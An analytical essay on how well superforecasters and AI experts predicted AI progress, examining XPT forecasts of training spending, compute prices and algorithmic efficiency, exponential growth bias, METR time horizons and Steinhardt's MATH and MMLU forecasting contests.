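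One team thought that developers would avoid experiments lasting more than a few months, which might limit how much they could spend on each one. This assumption has held up better. Epoch AI has since found that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers are on course to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow when runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

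The forecasters also had good reason to expect a slowdown at some point before 2050. Epoch AI now finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If that continued from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run in 2035 would cost more than the world economy produced in 2023. The cost of the most expensive runs may already be growing more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. Epoch AI also argues that, with AI investment close to $1 trillion a year, it would take "dramatic economic changes" for the production of computing power to speed up further.

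But a distant limit on spending is a poor reason to expect growth to stop soon. Cotra's model also capped spending, at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, or very roughly $250 billion. Spending would have to grow by about 40% a year on average to get from $35 million to that cap in 26 years. Superforecasters could have expected a plateau well before 2050 and still given much higher forecasts.

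The XPT's experts did little better. Their median for 2024 was $60 million, and even the top of their range for growth was well below the bottom of Epoch AI's. According to the tournament report, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. On this question, talking to superforecasters may have made the experts less accurate.

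### The price of chips

Outdated information distorted the forecasts of chip prices. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an old Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, and so predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Another team complained of "erroneous inputs" and a shallow pool of forecasters. Forecasters could have avoided these factual errors by checking current prices, which didn't require knowledge of machine learning.

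Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the results with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters' medians imply that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years from 2025 onwards. Some of this gap comes from the wording of the XPT question, which was about the retail price of raw computing power on a widely used processor, while Cotra also counted savings specific to machine learning, such as using less precise arithmetic. She also gave more weight to the chance that new technologies, such as computing with light, would eventually make compute much cheaper. Cotra was not confident about any of this and wrote that talking to a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

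So far the evidence favors Cotra's view. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI now estimates that the increase has been 1.49 times a year since 2023. However, performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A few years of uneven data cannot establish the average rate up to 2050, and the XPT teams had reasonable worries about physical limits and a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips.

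If spending doubles every 8.4 years and the price of compute halves every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters predicted on average, the compute used in the largest training run doubles about every 2.8 years. Epoch AI finds that that compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown fivefold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today if that growth continued until 2030. At the superforecasters' average pace, compute would reach about 3.5 times its current level in five years.

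### Algorithms and the ImageNet question

AlexNet is a neural network that achieved a breakthrough in 2012 in recognising photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. XPT participants forecast how much less compute a newer network would need to match AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI had kept a public table of such results, in which the best network of 2019 matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute.

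Continuing the trend takes only a little arithmetic. A 44-fold improvement is 1.64 orders of magnitude, and over seven years this comes to

1.64 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.235 OOM a year

or a halving of the required compute every 15 to 16 months. Ten more years at this rate would bring a further improvement of 10^2.35, or about 222-fold. One team did this calculation from 2020 to 2030 and multiplied the result by the 44 already achieved, for a total of 9,768. Most members of another team seem to have extrapolated in the same way.

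The superforecasters' median answers imply a halving every 1.6 years, or about 0.19 OOM a year, so they expected progress to slow only a little. Cotra, who used the same OpenAI data, assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that progress towards more general abilities would be harder than progress on a narrow test like ImageNet, which researchers can work towards directly.

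One team objected that "a rate of 44X" is very hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average, but 44-fold was the total over seven years, or about 72% a year. Seven years of progress are also less likely to be a fluke than one extreme result, although some caution was fair because OpenAI had tested only six networks. Another team wrote that "no one seems to know" and judged stagnation as plausible as further exponential growth.

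The question also had a practical flaw. Hardly anyone updated OpenAI's table, so some participants lowered their forecasts. One team thought the lack of updates might mean researchers had lost interest in efficiency, which turned out to be wrong. But if the organisers were going to settle the question from the table, a low forecast made sense even for someone who expected rapid progress.

Two months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI's researchers published better data, which put the rate in computer vision at about 0.4 OOM a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites about threefold a year, or 0.48 OOM, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests and finds progress of around ninefold a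 year among the models with the best algorithms, though its estimates range from threefold to 40-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate depends a lot on the choice of models. Some developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so anyone who later matched their results seemed to have made enormous progress.

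Part of algorithmic progress may come from compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. Both save more compute in larger systems than in small ones. If this is right, a forecaster who underestimates spending will also underestimate algorithmic progress in the largest models, even if they understand the algorithms perfectly.

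### Putting the forecasts into the models

Epoch AI's model, called the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that predicts how well a language model of a given size can imitate human writing. The better the imitation, the more text a judge has to read before telling it apart from a human expert's. Epoch AI assumed that AI would probably be transformative once it could produce something like a whole scientific paper without giving itself away, and estimated how much compute this would take. The model then calculates, for each year,

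effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

and checks whether the result exceeds the requirement. It does this many times, drawing each input at random from its range. If effective compute has passed the requirement by 2050 in 70% of these simulations, the model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by then.

Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with those of the XPT groups and left the rest of the model alone.

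| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | XPT experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| The group's own forecast for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs delay the predicted arrival of transformative AI by 29 years. Their assumption of slow growth in spending has the largest effect, closely followed by their assumption of slow algorithmic progress. The low starting figure of $35 million hardly matters.

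However, these inputs explain only about a third of the disagreement over 2070. They lower the model's probability by 23 percentage points, from 76% to 53%, but the superforecasters' own forecast was another 49 points lower. The experts' inputs lower the model's probability by 11 points, and their own forecast was also 49 points below the result.

Different definitions may explain part of this gap. In the post-tournament survey, "transformative AI" meant a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Epoch AI used the term for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if widely deployed, and its model only estimates whether developers could train such AI. The survey's question about AGI that could replace human labour is probably a closer match, but the superforecasters' 13% for 2070 is still 40 points below the model's 53%.

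The survey answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% and 10%. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but an error of a few points cannot explain a gap of 40 or 49 points.

The rest of the disagreement must concern parts of the model that the XPT's questions did not cover. Superforecasters may have thought transformative AI needs far more compute than Epoch AI estimated, or that imitating text will not lead to it. Or they may have expected businesses to adopt it slowly, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. Hadshar doubts that the forecasters would have accepted the model's assumptions. A superforecaster who had known exactly how fast spending would grow and algorithms would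 improve could still have forecast transformative AI for late in the century.

Cotra's model, known as biological anchors, gives a similar result. It estimates the compute requirement from biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime or that all animal brains performed over evolution. Cotra's own inputs give a 46% chance that developers can obtain the necessary compute by 2050. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' median forecasts for spending, chip prices and algorithms reduce this to about 20%, and that even their most aggressive forecasts give only 32%. Cotra's median date in 2020 was 2050, and the superforecasters' inputs would move it to about 2090. Yet the model still gives a probability of about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times the superforecasters' own figure.

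### Specialists' models were too slow as well

The specialists who built such models also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's review of a later version of Cotra's model, built by the researcher Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the rate they expected and about 140,000-fold at the rate in Epoch AI's data.

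The forecasters were close on spending and chip prices, and their main error was on algorithmic progress. They assumed about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Cotra started from OpenAI's ImageNet results and adjusted them downwards, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

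The superforecasters' median forecast for ImageNet works out to about 54% a year. That is somewhat closer to the measured rate than Cotra's estimate, which was the largest source of error in her forecast, though the superforecasters were answering a narrower question.

Epoch AI also sped up its own model. In October 2023 it raised its range for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs, not just the very largest. This and several other changes moved the model's median date from 2036 to 2029. Hadshar had therefore compared the superforecasters with assumptions that Epoch AI soon replaced with faster ones.

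These errors are hard to explain by a lack of technical knowledge alone. The superforecasters did give too little weight to growth in compute, as their critics say. But their biggest error was on how much companies would spend, which is largely a business question, and they stayed closest to the known trend on algorithms, the most technical of the three subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 XPT questions to come due, on subjects from AI to climate technology, and similarly found that neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. Applying that rule to AI spending would have required up-to-date data, but no experience of training a neural network.

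## Exponential growth bias and reasoned doubt about trends

XPT superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by about 10% a year, when it was more than doubling. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate any quantity that grows by a constant factor, even when they have all the figures they need. This error could lead to such a forecast, but a forecaster who doesn't make it can still give a low number, either because they don't know how fast the quantity has been growing or because they have a reason to expect a slowdown.

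### The bias and its formula

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as the "tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They found that more biased households borrow more and save less.

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias, asking people to continue growing series by intuition. When a series followed y = e^(bx), people's answers fitted e^(βbx), apart from a constant close to 1. The value of β was typically below 0.2, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If something doubles every year, a person with a β of 0.2 will continue the series as if it grew by 15% a year.

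The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, use a different formula, in which a single number α measures how accurately someone perceives compounding. If a quantity grows at a rate i in each of T periods, the person expects it to multiply by

(1 + αi)ᵀ + T(1 − α)i

The person calculates as if a fraction α of the growth compounded and the rest did not. At α = 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct. At α = 0, the person sees growth as a straight line. The table applies the formula to four years of growth at 140% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the cost of training frontier models.

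| Value of α | Calculation | Perceived growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.4⁴ | 33-fold |
| 0.53 (median person) | 1.742⁴ + 4 × 0.47 × 1.4 | 12-fold |
| 0 (fully biased) | 1 + 4 × 1.4 | 6.6-fold |

The median comes from an experiment with 569 people from a panel representative of the US population. Levy and Tasoff paid them for accuracy, gave them a week and let them use calculators. One question was, in effect, what $100 would be worth after growing by 10% in each of 20 periods. The right answer is $673, while linear growth would give $300. A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were almost exactly right.

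Whether the bias alone could explain the XPT's spending forecasts depends on the model. Imagine someone who knew that costs would grow 2.4-fold a year and started from the superforecasters' own figure of $35 million for 2024. In Levy and Tasoff's model, even full bias gives a forecast for 2030 of

$35 million × (1 + 6 × 1.4) ≈ $330 million

which is more than three times the superforecasters' median of about $100 million. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, a β of 0.2 gives almost exactly $100 million. The size of an error therefore does not reveal its cause. The teams' written reasons are more useful, and several teams had believed that spending had already stopped growing.

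### Whether education or better charts help

In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* by asking people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses rose in a nearly straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because those days had already passed, the underestimates can't be explained by people expecting the epidemic to slow down.

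*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a later version of the experiment, in which taking political science students through the arithmetic step by step reduced the error and increased their support for social distancing.

The way a question presents growth also affects the bias. In one experiment, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described a country with 974 infected people. They told some participants that the number grew by 9% a day and others that it doubled every eight days, which is nearly the same rate. Either way, the country would have about 13,000 cases after 30 days, whereas adding 9% of the original number each day gives only 3,600. On a question about faster growth, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that 90% of people showed the bias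 when they saw a growth rate and 67% when they saw a doubling time.

Logarithmic charts, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, help even more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people extended epidemic curves. They fell far short on ordinary charts but came close to the right answer on logarithmic ones. Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points did not help the people they tested. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), they report that showing a quantity that shrinks instead of growing did help.

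AI researchers mostly plot trends on logarithmic charts and quote doubling times, the forms in which people find growth easiest to judge. Readers of the field's papers therefore see growth in these forms, while newspaper readers may not. This could give specialists an advantage even if they are just as prone to exponential growth bias as anyone else.

The evidence on whether education reduces the bias is mixed. Levy and Tasoff found no link between the two, and a graph that participants could adjust did not help them. But Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people for *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022) and found less bias among those who knew more mathematics. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), people with a better mathematical education did no better at first but learned more from a short training.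 *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical training. A degree in machine learning is therefore unlikely to remove the bias completely.

People are also bad at noticing this bias in themselves. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, 2017) found that participants overestimated how accurate their answers to questions about exponential growth were and how well they could answer them with a spreadsheet. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, 2019) offered people help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay for it had little to do with how much it would help them.

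None of these experiments tested superforecasters, who choose to spend weeks on such questions and can check each other's calculations. Participants in the US panel also had time and tools, but they could earn at most 80 cents per question.

### How to tell bias from ignorance and from doubt

Suppose the cost of training a frontier model has been growing by 140% a year, and three forecasters all predict that it will be 12 times as high in four years. Anna knows the rate but has an α of 0.53. Ben compounds correctly but thinks the rate is 86% a year. Carla knows the rate and compounds correctly, but expects growth to stop after two years and ten months because companies will run out of electricity.

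Their forecasts are identical, but two questions can show how their reasoning differs. If asked how fast the cost has been growing, Anna and Carla will say 140% a year, and Ben will say 86%. If asked how high the cost would be after four more years of growth at the rate they gave, Anna and Ben will say 12 times as high, and Carla will say 33 times. To correct their forecasts, Anna needs a calculator, Ben needs a newer chart, and Carla needs evidence about the supply of electricity.

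A forecaster who writes down the extrapolated figure, departs from it and explains why is probably not showing exponential growth bias. For example, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It bases this prediction on the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers could increase that compute very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but not once it became a large part. The prediction may be wrong, but others can check it because it gives a cause and a date.

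In the XPT, the forecasters who took chip prices from an old Wikipedia article were in Ben's position. The team that extrapolated OpenAI's old compute trend and rejected the result because no company could afford it was in Carla's position. Errors like Anna's are harder to find in the forecasters' written reasons because few people mention a calculation they haven't done.

The test isn't perfect, because the bias can also influence which reasons people find convincing. A forecaster may calculate 33-fold growth correctly, feel it is absurd and then look for an obstacle. The reason they write down will be sincere, but they would not have looked for one if the extrapolation had felt plausible. One way to check is to ask what they would forecast if the obstacle disappeared. If Carla still said 12 after learning that electricity was plentiful, electricity was not the real reason for her forecast.

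### Benchmark scores need a different scale

Benchmark scores cannot grow exponentially for long because they cannot exceed 100%. They often follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest when systems start answering the many questions of medium difficulty.

Forecasters can straighten out such a curve by converting each score p into log-odds:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20, although it adds the same two percentage points as going from 2% to 4%. Going from 80% to 90% is again a step of 0.81.

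Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has made forecasts of this kind, admits to missing this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Todd names it as one of two reasons earlier forecasts were too low.

The table shows how much the choice of scale can matter. On an imaginary benchmark, AI starts at 2% and gains 0.8 in log-odds with each generation of models. Two forecasters extrapolate from the first two scores, one by adding the same number of points each generation and the other by multiplying by the same factor.

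| Generation | Actual score | Same points added | Same factor applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 5 | 53% | 14% | 96% |
| 7 | 85% | 18% | over 100% |

The forecaster who adds points predicts far too little progress, and might seem to have severe exponential growth bias. But the one who extrapolates exponentially without any bias is also badly wrong by the fifth generation. A low benchmark forecast may therefore come from choosing the wrong scale, which better intuition about compounding would not fix.

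### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, an AI-testing organisation, has a measure that avoids the 100% ceiling. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

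The 80% horizon is shorter, because a system has to be more reliable to reach it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the relationship is

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/s)

where s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If s is 0.7, it is about a seventh.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% horizon in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public begun in 2025. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

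The end of the year was 8.4 months away, so the superforecasters' median implies a doubling time of

8.4 ÷ log₂(3.5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.9 months

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. But in January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. That estimate was for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends. At the faster rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of December.

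A forecaster like Ben, who knew only the old rate, would have predicted about 3.4 hours. One like Anna, fully biased and thinking in months, would have added the new rate of 17.5% a month without compounding and predicted 3.7 hours. One like Carla could have predicted 3.5 hours by expecting the recent pace to slow by more than a third. The medians fit the old rate best, but the differences are too small to mean much, and the panel probably included people of all three kinds.

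Todd, a panelist, describes reasoning like Carla's. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd later put more weight on the new trend and predicted an 80% horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The longest measured horizon had doubled in less than three weeks. Even the 131-day trend would have raised it to only about 1.65 hours by then. The 1.5-hour baseline may have been out of date when the panel saw it, because horizons jump when developers release new models and METR needs time to test each one.

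Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week here means 40 hours at 50% success, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours with a steepness of 1, or 5.5 hours with a steepness of 0.7. Both are well above the median forecasts. The new results use a longer set of tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with the spring results.

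The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon had doubled only every seven months, it would have grown from 1.5 to eight hours by September 2027. All three groups therefore expected slower progress than the old trend, and the experts expected a greater slowdown than the superforecasters did.

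The experts knew more about AI, yet they gave almost the same forecast for the end of 2026 and a later date for the eight-hour horizon. This weakens the claim that superforecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress because they know too little about machine learning. A better explanation is something both groups shared, such as an outdated growth rate or a habit of expecting fast trends to slow down. However, LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so we can't tell from their median what people who train models would have said.

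Forecasters had respectable reasons to doubt the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who suspected this could reasonably have expected progress to slow once horizons passed 30 minutes.

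Other critics accept that the horizon is growing but doubt that we can learn much from it about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone who agrees with Naam could forecast a very long horizon for next year and still expect AGI to take decades.

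### When growth stops

Expecting exponential growth to continue can be as serious a mistake as underestimating it. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite an estimate that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days at the start of the pandemic. At that rate, 974 cases would grow to more than the population of the world in 69 days. Everyone who understood the arithmetic also knew that growth had to slow down before then.

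World population is a more instructive case because the limit was less obvious. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the previous two thousand years of population growth and found that the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They didn't mean the date literally, but they thought growth was speeding up. Within about a decade the growth rate had peaked, and it has since fallen by more than half as people have had fewer children. In 1968, close to the peak, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that mass starvation was imminent.

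The clock speed of personal computers' processors rose from about 100 megahertz in the mid-1990s to more than 3 gigahertz a decade later. Another decade at that pace would have brought it to around 100 gigahertz, but faster chips produced too much heat, and today's fastest run at about 6 gigahertz. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, so a forecaster needed to know which trend heat would limit. Technical knowledge can help here, because a chart of past speeds would not have shown the limit coming.

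METR makes a similar point about its own chart. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs evidence other than the chart to predict when it will happen.

Doubt that a trend will continue should lower long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a trend will stop. The chance that it continues for 26 years, the period covered by the XPT's spending forecasts for 2050, is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%, so someone with this much doubt should forecast spending far below the extrapolated figure. But the chance that a trend continues for the 8.4 months of the LEAP question is about 93%, so the same person's median for that question should have stayed close to 5.8 hours.

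The chance that growth continues for six years is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A forecaster with this much doubt who knew that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year should still have given a median for 2030 on the trend line, at about $6.7 billion. To arrive at the superforecasters' $100 million from the same starting point, that forecaster would have had to see an even chance of growth stopping within about 14 months.

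## How forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 turned out

The third premise of the charge is that superforecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress. Two early sets of forecasts now have enough results to test this. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first in August 2021, and the XPT's participants made the second a year later.

### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

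Steinhardt asked what the best AI score would be on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, became famous. A 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, co-written by Kelsey Piper, described both. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians, and solvers have to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. When it came out in early 2021, the best AI system got about 7% right, while the computer science students its creators tested got between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. Guessing gives about 25%, and GPT-3 had scored 44%.

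The 60 to 70 forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years, or roughly $20 per person per question. Planned Obsolescence and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both call them superforecasters. But Hypermind, not Good Judgment, recruited them, and Steinhardt later suspected that they weren't especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried very hard. Their mistakes are therefore weaker evidence about Good Judgment's superforecasters than these accounts suggest.

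| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH. The other two results fell inside the ranges, and AI did slightly worse on the altered images than they expected.

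The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematics, which Google published on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The forecasters would still have badly misjudged what AI was about to do, so a single score on a single date is a noisy measure of how well they foresaw AI progress.

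Machine-learning researchers seem to have done no better that year. Steinhardt had not written down a number, but he said in 2021 that the forecasters had surprised him by predicting more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He called the idea that AI might then reach 80% by 2028 "wild", and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. MATH's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Someone told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

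This impression can't be scored, so it is weak evidence, but it contradicts the charge that superforecasters know too little about machine learning, because the people who knew most about the field apparently expected slower progress than the generalists did. Surveys by AI Impacts offer similar evidence. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning researchers in mid-2022 expected it to take years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' forecasts had been reasonably well calibrated overall, but too slow on language and too fast on games and robotics.

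Low pay and clumsy software don't fully explain the generalists' mistake either. Hypermind's website limited the range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for an unrestricted forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. That forecast implied about a 75% chance that the score would be below 50.3%, which Minerva achieved in 2022.

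### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within his expectations. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU.

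Their error on MMLU illustrates what critics mean when they say that generalists don't understand the technology. At one point Hypermind's median was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out on his blog that a developer could reach about 74.2% just by combining two published advances, Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data and Minerva's extra training on mathematics. The forecasters therefore expected a year of research to achieve less than combining two existing methods could. They had about another month to revise their forecasts, but the result still fell far outside their range.

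Steinhardt's forecast for MATH shows how technical knowledge can help. He listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts, more mathematical training data and a larger model, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The score rose by a little under 20. He later attributed about 11 points to GPT-4, which was bigger than Minerva, better balanced and trained on more data, and another 8 to a step that taught it to write out its solutions line by line. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Most of the improvements on his list happened, so he was roughly right about the causes. But the Metaculus crowd was at least as accurate, and Metaculus doesn't choose its members for technical training, although many of them may have had it.

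The XPT had asked about scores in 2024, so Steinhardt could not properly grade its participants in 2023. He used Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of the actual results and calculated the chance that each result would exceed a group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated group, that chance should be about 5%.

| Chance of exceeding the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
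| AI domain experts | 15% | 30% |

Both groups were too sure that scores would stay low, especially the superforecasters. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They had missed the news of Minerva's result, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better on this question simply because they had heard it in time. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence for their view, since people who work in a field hear its news sooner, but a superforecaster could have avoided the mistake with a web search.

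By the end of 2024 the best score on MATH was 94.8%, according to Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The AI experts' median forecast had been 80%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the contest that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for that conclusion. The first year's researchers were mostly people Steinhardt had chatted with in hallways, while the second year's were Steinhardt himself and the few AI specialists in the XPT. Steinhardt suspects that researchers who register a forecast are better at forecasting than those who don't, and that people forecast more carefully when money is at stake. Either effect could make the researchers appear to have improved even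 if none of them had learned anything.

Some participants also had private information. One person who forecast for both Hypermind and the XPT knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and so did not answer that question. Anyone else who knew the score and answered would have looked like an excellent forecaster.

### How strongly the XPT results favour the experts

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score the XPT's own answers. Four of the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by then were about what AI could do. Besides MATH and MMLU, they covered QuALITY, a test of how well AI understands long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

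| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

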